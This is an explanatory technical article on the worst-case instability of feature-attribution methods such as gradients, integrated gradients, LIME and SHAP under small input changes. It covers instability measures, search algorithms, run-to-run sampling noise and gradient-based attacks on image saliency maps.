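# Worst-case instability of feature-attribution explanations under small input changes

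## Feature attributions and how their instability is measured

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction by a machine-learning model. People compute these scores when a model is too complicated to read directly, as most neural networks are. When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and the scores can be drawn as a picture called a saliency map.

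The scores can be unstable, meaning that two nearly identical inputs with the same prediction sometimes receive very different attributions. Since about 2017, researchers have written algorithms that search for the pair of neighbouring inputs whose attributions differ most. The instability they find depends on the attribution method, the measure of change, and how thoroughly the algorithm searches.

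### A loan application

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The model has four inputs: existing debt, missed payments, years in the current job, and income. The average applicant scores 0.60. One applicant scores 0.38, and the bank refuses the loan. An attribution divides the shortfall of 0.22 among the four inputs. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) use credit as one of their motivating cases in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, noting that the lender and the borrower might both want to know why an algorithm rated somebody a risk.

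Now suppose a second applicant has the same debt, the same payment record and the same job history, and earns a hundred dollars a year more. The model again returns 0.38. The attributions (invented, but of a kind that real searches turn up) look like this:

| Feature | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Missed payments | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Years in current job | +0.03 | +0.02 |
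| Income | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Total | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The first applicant would probably conclude that debt was the problem, while the second would conclude that it hardly mattered, even though nothing about the two people accounts for the difference.

### Four ways to compute the scores

The model's output on an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ is $f(x)$, and the attribution $\phi(x)$ is a vector of $d$ scores. The formulas below follow *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts the common methods into one notation.

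The simplest attribution is the **gradient**, $\phi_i=\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is how fast the output changes when feature $i$ alone increases slightly. It takes little compute, but it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. In Sarpong and Commey's example, $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, the output is 0.993 higher at $x=1$ than at $x=0$, but the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034.

**Integrated gradients** deals with this by averaging. The user picks a baseline $x^0$, an input that stands for the absence of information (a black image, say), and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to $x$:

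$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example just given this yields 0.993, the whole difference. In general the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x^0)$.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) scores features using only the model's predictions. It generates random variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the predictions, giving more weight to variations closer to the original input. The fitted model's coefficients are the scores.

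**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods that borrow a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are "present", the others having values taken from a baseline or averaged over a set of background records. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

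where $N$ is the set of all features. The formula looks worse than it is. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all possible orders. The scores in the loan table are of this kind, with the average applicant as the starting point. An exact calculation needs the value of $v$ for all $2^d$ sets, which is generally out of reach beyond about twenty features, so most SHAP software works from a sample.

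Tree ensembles are an exception. A decision tree compares inputs with a series of thresholds, such as whether debt is above 12,000, and returns the number at the end of the branch it follows. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or XGBoost, combines many such trees. Its output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless as an explanation. But the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the branching structure to compute Shapley values exactly, in time that grows with the number and size of the trees rather than with $2^d$.

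### The search problem

Ghorbani and colleagues put the search for instability in a form that nearly all later work shares. Take a model and an input $x$, and look for a nearby input $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\; D\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon,\quad \text{prediction}(x')=\text{prediction}(x).$$

$D$ measures the difference between two attributions. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed between the two inputs. The maximum is the worst-case instability at $x$, and the worst pair is the input and the neighbour where a search found the largest change. A white-box search uses the model's gradients to select the next neighbour to test, while a black-box search only queries the model and the explanation method.

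The model, the attribution method, the baseline and the background records stay fixed, and only the input changes. This separates the problem from others with similar names. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish attacks that perturb an input from attacks that alter the model, the data, or both. A lender with something to hide could retrain its model so that the decisions stay the same but the attributions look harmless, or it could keep the model and choose different background records. Changing the reference can change the attributions even for a simple function. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where integrated gradients gives each feature ½ with baseline $(0,0)$ but gives $(0,1)$ with baseline $(1,0)$. Both results are correct, because they compare the input with different references.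 Such manipulations require control over the model or the explanation software, whereas a change to the input requires neither and can happen by accident through measurement error.

### What counts as near, and what counts as different

The choice of distance between inputs matters more when there are many features. Ghorbani and colleagues limit the largest change to any single feature (the $\ell_\infty$ distance) to tightly control how far each pixel can move. Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, limits the total instead. The two distances are close for four loan features but can be far apart for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1 but a Euclidean distance of almost 39.

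Tabular data pose a different problem because their features have different units. A change of ten is negligible for income in dollars but large for a count of missed payments, so $\varepsilon$ has no meaning until someone rescales the features. Categorical features, such as the type of a criminal charge, have no small changes. For such data, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) compares $x$ only with other records in the data set within $\varepsilon$ of it, rather than with artificial neighbours.

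For the difference between attributions, the obvious choice is Euclidean distance again. Between the two columns of the loan table it is 0.13. The first column has a length of 0.17, so the attribution has moved by about three quarters of its own size. Whether the raw figure or the proportion matters more depends on the use, and Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, report three versions side by side:

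- the plain change, $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$
- the change divided by the distance between the inputs, $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\,/\,\|x-x'\|_2$
- the same ratio with both changes taken relative to the size of the original attribution and the original input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate as a measure of robustness for explanations. It is the largest ratio that a search finds near a point between the change in the explanation and the distance from that point.

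Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola hold that no single value of the ratio is ideal, and a linear model shows why. If $f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$, the gradient is the weight vector $w$ at every point, so no search over inputs can change it, as Ghorbani and colleagues observe. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline give $w_i(x_i-x_i^0)$, which changes with the input at a rate of up to the largest weight. This change is correct, because more debt should mean a larger score for debt, so a ratio above zero is not in itself a fault. A very low ratio is not always good either. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) warns that a model might reach its most robust attributions only after its accuracy has fallen to chance.

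Many readers of an explanation care more about the order of the features than about their scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When the features in the loan example are ranked by the size of their scores, debt falls from first to third, missed payments rise from second to first, job history falls from third to fourth, and income rises from fourth to second. The correlation is exactly zero. Top-k overlap is a cruder measure, defined as the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that stay in the top $k$. For the loan pair it is 0 with $k=1$ and ½ with $k=2$.

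Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, relay the objection that rank measures can penalise a change in attribution unfairly. For example, if a saliency map that picks out the thin outline of a dog is shifted sideways by one pixel, a viewer sees the same picture, but the overlap between the two sets of top pixels could be close to zero.

### Holding the prediction fixed

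If the model's prediction differs between $x$ and $x'$, the explanation should differ too. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore require the predicted class to stay the same. Some measures omit this requirement, including the three formulas that Myana and colleagues use for random perturbations, which cover all inputs within the budget, whatever the model predicts there. This can matter a lot because even small perturbations can often change the prediction. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent.

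They also argue that requiring neighbours to have the same predicted class is not enough. This seems right, at least for methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Repayment probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 may both lead to "approve", but the scores must add up to different totals. If the output changes by $\Delta$, the attribution from any such method must change by at least $|\Delta|/\sqrt{d}$ in Euclidean distance. Kiourti and colleagues therefore admit only neighbours for which the model's raw score for the predicted class stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the original. They also replace the maximum over neighbours with an average, which measures typical instability and can be small even when the worst-case instability is large.

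### Why a search gives only a lower bound

A search tries a finite number of inputs, so the largest change it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, which may be much larger. Finding a large change therefore shows that the explanation is unstable at that point. If the search finds only small changes, the explanation may be stable, or the search may have missed larger ones.

This also affects comparisons between attribution methods, because the same search can work well on one and badly on another. Myana and colleagues left Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that chooses its path by discrete steps, out of their gradient-based test because its attribution jumps as the input changes, which makes gradients a poor guide to where the worst neighbour lies. A low instability score on that test would have been weak evidence that the method is stable.

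LIME and the sampled versions of SHAP draw random variations, so two runs on the same record give somewhat different scores. An algorithm that looks for the largest change will tend to pick out draws that happen to differ a lot, so sampling noise will inflate the measured instability unless the experimenter averages over enough runs.

The simplest search adds random noise many times and keeps the largest change in the attribution. It usually finds a smaller change than a directed search does, mostly because the input has many dimensions. Suppose the attribution responds to the equally weighted sum of the changes to all $d$ input values, each of size $\varepsilon$. A directed search gives every change the same sign, for a total of $d\varepsilon$. With random signs the changes mostly cancel, and the typical total is about $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. For an image of 150,528 numbers, the directed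 search's total is about 388 times larger.

Real networks are less extreme, since they respond to many combinations of pixels at once and random noise will affect some of them. Myana and colleagues ran random and directed searches on six image classifiers, using photographs from the ImageNet collection and allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.1. The random search drew 50 perturbations per image. The directed search followed gradients for 100 steps from each of three starting points and had to keep the predicted class. For integrated gradients, the directed search found changes in the attributions 1.8 to 3.7 times as large as the random search did, depending on the classifier. On EfficientNet, for instance, the plain Euclidean change was 0.35 with the random search and 1.27 with the directed one.

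The classifier EVA-02 was an exception on the relative measure, where random draws reached 134 and the directed search only 66. This is probably because the directed search was maximising the angle between the two attributions. A search that maximises one kind of difference can miss large differences of another kind, which is one more reason to treat its result as a lower bound. Even so, 50 random draws would have understated the plain Euclidean change on all six classifiers.

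### An example small enough to do by hand

The model $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ returns the larger of its two inputs. Its output is 1.00 at both $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$, so the two points meet even the strictest constraint on the prediction, that it stay exactly the same. The Euclidean distance between them is $0.01\sqrt2$, or about 0.014.

At the first point, only $x_1$ affects the output, so the gradient is $(1,0)$. At the second point, the gradient is $(0,1)$. The gradient changes by $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and the ratio of this change to the distance between the points is 100.

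The Shapley values, with zero as the baseline, average over the two orders in which the features can be added. At the first point, adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1.00, and adding it second raises the output from 0.99 to 1.00, so its score is the average of 1.00 and 0.01, which is 0.505. The score for $x_2$ is the average of 0.99 and 0, which is 0.495. At the second point the two scores are swapped. Each score has changed by 0.01, the same amount as each input, so the ratio is 1.

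Integrated gradients with a zero baseline does no better than the plain gradient here. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to either point stays on one side of the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, where the gradient is constant, so averaging along the line changes nothing. A simplified LIME, which fits a linear model to equally weighted Gaussian variations with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives an intermediate result. Its variations fall on both sides of the diagonal, and each coefficient equals the share of variations in which that feature is the larger one.

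| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Change-to-distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Linear fit to Gaussian variations | (0.528, 0.472) | (0.472, 0.528) | 5.6 |
| Shapley values, baseline zero | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

This ratio differs by a factor of a hundred across the methods, but the rank measures are the same for all of them. In every row, the top feature changes, so the top-1 overlap is zero, and the rank correlation is −1.

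The disagreement widens as the points move closer together. For $(1,\,1-t)$ and $(1-t,\,1)$, the gradient's ratio is $1/t$, which grows without bound as $t$ shrinks, while its Euclidean change stays at 1.41. The Shapley ratio stays at 1, and its Euclidean change goes to zero. The top feature still flips for every $t$ above zero.

So whether the Shapley values are stable here depends on the measure, and the right measure depends on how people use the scores. Applicants who saw both scores would each see two nearly equal reasons. But if the bank's letter named only the main reason, the two applicants would be given different reasons.

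## Searching housing and criminal-justice records for the worst pair

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran one of the first systematic searches for unstable explanations. They first plotted LIME and SHAP scores at several points in artificial data with two features, for a linear classifier and a small neural network. The scores were fairly stable for the linear classifier. For the network, they varied a lot between some neighbouring points, and LIME often disagreed with SHAP. Judging such plots by eye is subjective, and nobody can draw one for a dozen features, so the two researchers looked for a numerical measure instead.

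### A ratio and a small budget

The number they chose is the local Lipschitz estimate. For a record $x$ it is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. The standard version covers the whole input space, which makes little sense for explanations because a cottage and a tower block should get different explanations. The local version covers only the neighbours of one record.

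The formula does not require the prediction to stay the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say they have in mind changes too slight to affect it much, but their search does not enforce this. If the predicted price of a neighbouring house differs by \$1,000, for example, SHAP scores for 13 features have to change by at least \$277 in Euclidean distance. So part of any ratio they report may be a correct response to a changed prediction.

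Finding the maximum is hard for two reasons. Most of the explanation methods they studied are not differentiable from end to end, so a search cannot follow a gradient towards larger ratios. Each evaluation is also expensive, because a single LIME or SHAP explanation can take thousands of model predictions. They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, a black-box search for functions that are costly to evaluate. It usually works as follows:

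1. Compute the attribution at $x$ and at a few random neighbours, and record the ratio for each neighbour.
2. Fit a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, to the recorded ratios. For any untested neighbour, this model gives a predicted ratio and a standard deviation, which is small close to neighbours already tested and large far from them.
3. Use the predictions to pick the most promising untested neighbour. A common criterion is the expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,r(x')-r^*)]$, where $r(x')$ is the unknown ratio at $x'$ and $r^*$ is the best ratio so far.
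4. Run the explanation method at that neighbour and record the true ratio.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the largest ratio on record.

Suppose the best ratio so far is 5. The statistical model predicts 4.8 for one neighbour, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 4.0 for another, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected improvement is about 0.02 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The search tries the second, even though its predicted ratio is lower, because so little is known about it. These calculations are cheap, since they involve only the statistical model. (Genetic algorithms, which some later searches use, also need only queries.)

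Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limited the search to 200 calls per record for most explanation methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. They let each feature move by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$, which gives a box around $x$ that is easier to search than the ball in the formula. With 13 features the box has $2^{13}=8{,}192$ corners, so 40 calls leave nearly all of it unexplored, and the true maximum could be far above the ratio they found.

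### House prices in Boston

The tabular experiments used several standard data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection, with a random forest trained on each. The search ran on each of 200 randomly drawn test records (the caption to the results gives 100), for LIME and SHAP only.

Their detailed example comes from the Boston housing data. Each record describes a district by 13 features, such as crime rate, average rooms per home and pupils per teacher, and the forest predicts the median house price. They chart one district's scores above those of the neighbour that the search found. They call the two records "extremely close" and the explanations "considerably different". The ratio is 6.98 for SHAP and 18.17 for LIME.

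If all 13 features moved by the full 0.1, the two records would be 0.36 apart, and a ratio of 18.17 would mean that LIME's attribution changed by about 6.6. The original data give prices in thousands of dollars. If the scores are in those units, the change is \$6,600 when it all falls on one feature, or about \$1,800 per feature when it is spread evenly. The corresponding figures for SHAP are \$2,500 and \$700. These are upper limits. The same ratios could also come from a pair only 0.001 apart, in which case LIME's scores would have changed by about \$18 in total, which is too little to matter to a reader.

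The ratio also depends on the units, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe it as unitless. SHAP's scores for a house price are amounts of money, so recording prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would multiply the ratio by 1,000. They also do not mention rescaling the features. In the raw data, a change of 0.1 is trivial for the property-tax rate but large for the concentration of nitric oxides, which stays below 1.

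### Defendants in the COMPAS data

Researchers use the COMPAS data on criminal defendants to study predictions of reoffending. Most of the features are categorical, so a search that changed them continuously would produce impossible records, such as a defendant with a value of 0.93 on a yes-or-no felony feature.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore compared only real records, requiring $x'$ to come from the test set of about 600 defendants and lie within 0.1 of $x$. This makes the search trivial, because the explanation method runs only once on each record and a computer can then compare all of the roughly 180,000 pairs, keeping those that are close enough. The result is the exact maximum for that set of records, at least if the explanation method is deterministic. It still depends on who is in the test set, since adding defendants can only raise it. A defendant with no close neighbour gets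 no estimate.

For the criminal-justice records, the model being explained was a logistic regression instead of a random forest. At the pair with the largest ratio in the test set, the ratio was 3.63 for SHAP and 0.67 for LIME, the reverse of their order on the Boston data. If the distance is Euclidean, the two defendants' SHAP scores differ by at most 0.36 in total and their LIME scores by at most 0.067. On a probability scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.36 would be serious because it could change which feature is the main reason for a defendant's prediction, while a shift of 0.067 would often leave the main reason unchanged.

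The budget of 0.1 is puzzling, though, because categories are usually coded as zeros and ones, which puts two defendants who differ in any category at least 1 apart. If all the features were coded this way, only exact copies would be within 0.1 of each other. Either the features were on some other scale, or the closest pairs differed only in finer-grained numbers such as age, but the paper does not specify which.

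The SHAP result is a little surprising because the model is a logistic regression, which is smooth. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that smoothness limits how fast exact Shapley values can change. A high ratio would require either a steep model or error in the estimated scores.

### What happens at a tree split

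The random forests raise a different problem because their output jumps. For example, a single decision tree might approve a loan for anyone who earns more than \$40,000 or owes less than \$12,000. It returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so the baseline applicant, who earns little and owes a lot, gets 0.

Two applicants each earn \$50,000, but one owes \$11,999 and the other \$12,001. The tree approves both. For the first applicant, either income or debt alone would be enough for approval, so the Shapley values are ½ for income and ½ for debt. For the second, only income would be enough, so the values are 1 and 0. A \$2 difference in debt therefore removes debt from the explanation without changing the prediction. Both explanations are correct, so whether the jump is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*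 that stability is desirable to the extent that people want to learn about patterns in the world.

In a tree ensemble, exact Shapley values stay constant until a feature crosses a threshold, and then they can jump. *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness* (Pala and García-Cuesta, 2024) calls the flat areas regions of explanation constancy and describes each as the set of inputs that follow the same branch. This description is slightly too loose. Both loan applicants follow the same branch, since the tree approves them on income alone without using their debt, but their scores differ because the Shapley formula also uses the tree's output with income set to the baseline's value.

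The ratio of such a jump to the distance between the two points has no upper limit, as with the gradient of $\max(x_1,x_2)$. If crossing a threshold changes the attribution by 0.2, two points on either side of it have a ratio of 200 when they are 0.001 apart and 2,000 when they are 0.0001 apart. In a search around a fixed record, only the neighbour moves, so the ratio can rise to roughly the jump divided by the record's distance from the threshold. The estimate then depends more on how close the record is to a threshold than on how much its explanation can change.

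Adding trees does not remove the problem. A forest's Shapley values are the average of its trees' Shapley values, so if the value for one tree in a hundred jumps by 0.2, the forest's value jumps by only 0.002. But a forest has many more thresholds, and some of them will be very close to any given record. At a distance of 0.00001, a jump of 0.002 gives a ratio of 200 again.

Pala and García-Cuesta mapped this for random forests on four small data sets. They varied two features over a 100-by-100 grid around selected records and plotted both the change in the SHAP scores and the ratio. The ratio was highest right beside the record, including in places where the change in the scores was negligible.

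This probably doesn't entirely undermine the Boston result. A random point in a 13-dimensional box of this size lies about 0.2 from the centre, and a search with 40 calls is unlikely to land within 0.001 of it. A Gaussian process also models the ratio as varying smoothly, so it is poorly suited to finding a narrow spike. The ratios of 6.98 and 18.17 are therefore more likely to reflect sizeable changes in the explanation at moderate distances than tiny changes next to the record. But a better search would have returned larger ratios, possibly much larger, without finding a worse explanation.

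The simplest remedy is to report the largest change in the explanation within the budget, without dividing by distance. A jump of 0.2 then counts as 0.2 at any distance. Pala and García-Cuesta instead keep the ratio and average it over 10,000 neighbours, each within 0.01 of the record on every feature (with all features rescaled to run from 0 to 1). They count only neighbours with the same predicted label as the record. On this measure, averages for forests ranged from 0.55 on a data set of wines to 1.75 on one of glass fragments.

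A single decision tree scored exactly 0 on the wines, because no neighbour crossed a threshold that affected the explanation. It was also less accurate than the forest, classifying 88.9 per cent of the test wines correctly against 100 per cent. On a data set of wheat seeds, a single tree averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 2.02, which suggests many records at or near zero and a few far above. The average reasonably summarises what usually happens near a record, but the worst pair can easily score much higher.

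Other papers have computed the ratio without searching for the worst pair. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used only three neighbours per record, made by adding standard normal noise. For standardised data, this noise typically moves every feature by a large part of its normal range, so the measure avoids the spike but is hardly local. By this measure, SHAP was the most robust method for both logistic regression and naive Bayes.

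### LIME's bins

LIME's explanation can change abruptly even when the model's output does not. The blog post *shift in lime explanations* describes how LIME typically handles tabular data. It sorts each feature's values into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data, and then converts each variation of the record to binary. A feature gets a 1 if its value falls in the same bin as in the original record and a 0 otherwise. LIME fits its linear model to these ones and zeros.

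For the simple model $f(x)=x$, with data spread evenly between 0 and 1, the record $x=0.499$ falls in the second bin. Variations in that bin have an average output of 0.375 and all the others average 0.542, so the score for $x$ is −0.167. The record $x=0.501$ falls in the third bin, where the average is 0.625 against 0.458 elsewhere, so its score is +0.167 and the feature now counts in favour of the prediction instead of against it. The score changes by 0.333 however close the two records are, as long as they lie on opposite sides of the boundary between these bins. This pair is 0.002 apart, which gives a ratio of 167.

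The model here is a straight line with a gradient of 1 everywhere. Both scores are accurate in a sense, since being in the second quarter of the data goes with a below-average output and being in the third goes with an above-average one. But a reader who sees only "−0.167" cannot tell that a slightly larger input would have reversed the sign. LIME's software lets users turn off the bins. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used that software but do not say which setting they chose, so some of LIME's high ratio on the Boston data could come from bin edges.

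### Noise between runs

The ratio also magnifies the sampling noise in LIME and SHAP, because it divides by the distance between the inputs. Suppose the true scores at two points are identical, but random sampling makes the estimates differ by 0.01. If the points are 0.1 apart, the ratio is only 0.1, but if they are 0.001 apart, it is 10. A search for large ratios will therefore tend to move towards $x$, whatever the model.

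Picking the maximum adds a further bias, which grows with the number of neighbours measured. If 40 neighbours all have the same true value and the measurement errors are normally distributed, the largest measurement will on average be 2.2 standard deviations too high. With 200 neighbours, it will be 2.7 too high.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the noise is. The researchers kept the model and the input fixed and ran SHAP five times per record, each time with a new random sample of 100 background records, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. That gives ten pairs of runs for each record. They tested five kinds of model on four data sets, including Give Me Some Credit, whose test set has 9,000 borrowers.

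For those borrowers, the scores from a single run were on average a Euclidean distance of 0.006 to 0.010 from the scores computed with the full training set as background, depending on the model. Two separate runs would therefore differ by roughly 0.01. That is small next to the change of 0.13 between the two loan applicants in the previous section's table, but it can produce a large ratio when the two inputs are very close together. If the two COMPAS defendants were about 0.003 apart, noise of 0.01 would be enough by itself to produce their figure of 3.63. This comparison is rough because the data and models differ.

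Rankings were much noisier. With the neural network FT-Transformer, two runs on the same borrower gave different sets of top-three features in 49 per cent of comparisons and a different top feature in 43 per cent. In two smaller data sets, the top feature changed in only 4 per cent of comparisons for German credit applicants and 6 per cent for diabetes patients. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings change easily when many features have similar, small scores.

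One German credit applicant shows how bad it can get. The model rated this person a bad risk with a probability of 0.94, so the decision was not close. These are some of the scores from the five runs:

| Feature | Median score | Lowest to highest score | Best to worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Current account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 |
| Amount of credit | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
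| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

No two runs agreed on the top three features. A search that compared this applicant with a neighbour, using one run for each, could therefore report a very unstable worst pair when the difference came only from variation between runs. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the data set, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

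The noise has two sources. One is the choice of background records, which an experimenter can keep fixed throughout the search. The other is that SHAP usually evaluates only a sample of the possible feature subsets. The German credit data have 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, of which SHAP evaluated at most 1,024. When Hwang and colleagues eliminated background variation by using all 790 training records, the top three features still changed in about 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons for the neural networks. The diabetes data have eight features and only 256 subsets, which SHAP could cover completely, and there the full background reduced the disagreement to zero after rounding. Boston's 13 features give 8,192 subsets, so a SHAP search on those data would probably have had some sampling noise even with a fixed background.

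If using the full background takes too much computation, a larger sample helps. For the borrowers, going from 100 background records to 1,600 cut the disagreement over the top three features from 49 to 19 per cent. Summarising the background by a few cluster centres takes less computation and gives similar results across runs, but the scores were three to eight times further from the full-background scores than those from random samples. The top three features also differed from the full-background version in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

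Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs instead of one. In a search for worst pairs, repeated runs on the unchanged record would show how much of the measured change is noise. Averaging 25 runs at each point would cut the noise to a fifth but take 25 times as much computation. The experimenter should also recompute the explanations for the worst pair found with fresh random draws, because the search partly selects for noise that exaggerates the change. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP avoids sampling noise, but its explanations can still jump at splits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much noise contributed to the Boston and COMPAS ratios.

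### Images and gradient-based explanations

Their remaining experiments are less exposed to these problems. They applied the same search to images, where they could include gradient-based methods, which return the same scores every time. On handwritten digits, small changes affected all seven explanation methods they tested. LIME was the most sensitive, despite having only 40 calls per image, compared with 200 for the gradient methods. They attributed this to LIME scoring whole patches of pixels at once. They concluded that methods like LIME and SHAP are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones, although their design cannot separate real instability from sampling noise.

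The search was too slow to repeat on many photographs, so it was run on only a few. One of these, a picture of a bull mastiff, is perhaps the best evidence in the paper. The model was a neural network, and the explanation was a plain gradient saliency map, with no bins or random sampling. The original and changed photographs look almost the same to a person, and the network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other. Yet the two saliency maps are very different. The gradient of such a network can also jump, so the ratio may be no more meaningful here than it is for trees, but the difference between the maps is visible without computing the ratio. The search found the changed photograph with about 200 queries in a space of 150,528 pixel values, without using the network's gradients to decide where to look.

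## Gradient attacks on image saliency maps

The search that found the changed mastiff photograph only queried the network. In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues had already tried a white-box search that changed every pixel at once. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) credit them with introducing the idea of adversarial perturbations to explanations. The 2017 scores come from small networks of that period and are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the algorithm.

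### The algorithm

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back through the network to the pixels. For each method, they took the absolute values of the scores and divided them by their total, so the scores $R_i(x)$ in a map add up to 1. Without this step, an attack could succeed just by making the whole map brighter.

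The search also needs a number to increase, and they tried three:

- The top-k attack lowers the share of the $k$ pixels that scored highest in the original map. With $B$ for that set of pixels, $D=-\sum_{i\in B}R_i(x)$.
- The centre-of-mass attack moves the map's centre, which is the average pixel position weighted by score, as far as possible from where it was.
- The targeted attack, which they added in the 2019 version of the paper, raises the share of a region $A$ that the experimenter picks, so $D=\sum_{i\in A}R_i(x)$.

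The rest is the same for all three:

1. Start at the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $D$: $x^{p}=x^{p-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D)$.
4. If any value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, clip it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. Then discard every image with a changed label and return the one with the largest $D$ among the rest.

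Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny effect on $D$ changes as much as one with a large effect. This suits the $\ell_\infty$ budget, which allows every pixel to change by up to $\varepsilon$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ was at most 8, so a pixel could reach its limit within 16 of the 300 steps, leaving plenty of steps to reverse early changes.

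The label matters only in step 5. The earlier steps do not constrain the prediction, so the search could in principle waste most of its iterations on images that the network classifies differently from the original.

### Why a ReLU network gives no direction

Step 2 fails on many networks. Many image classifiers apply a ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$, at each neuron. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, as *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out, so its plain gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the boundaries. The attack has to differentiate that gradient, but the second derivatives are zero, so it has no direction to follow.

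The earlier example $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is a network of this kind, because it equals $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At $(1.00,\,0.99)$ the saliency map is $(1,0)$, and it stays $(1,0)$ under any very small change, so the search cannot detect that the map flips to $(0,1)$ a short distance away. All the curvature is at the kinks, and a search will almost never land exactly on one. The second derivative is undefined there, and *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats it as an infinitely narrow spike.

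Ghorbani and colleagues solved this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, while computing the search direction. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) uses the same substitution and gives the formula

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta=10$, the smoothed example has the map $(0.525,\,0.475)$ at the starting point. The first score now falls by about 2.5 per unit as $x_1$ decreases, and by the same amount as $x_2$ increases. A top-1 attack with a step of 0.01 therefore moves to $(0.99,\,1.00)$. On the original ReLU network, the output there is still 1.00 and the map has flipped to $(0,1)$.

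That last check is essential because a change found on the smoothed network may not work on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their altered images worked on both.

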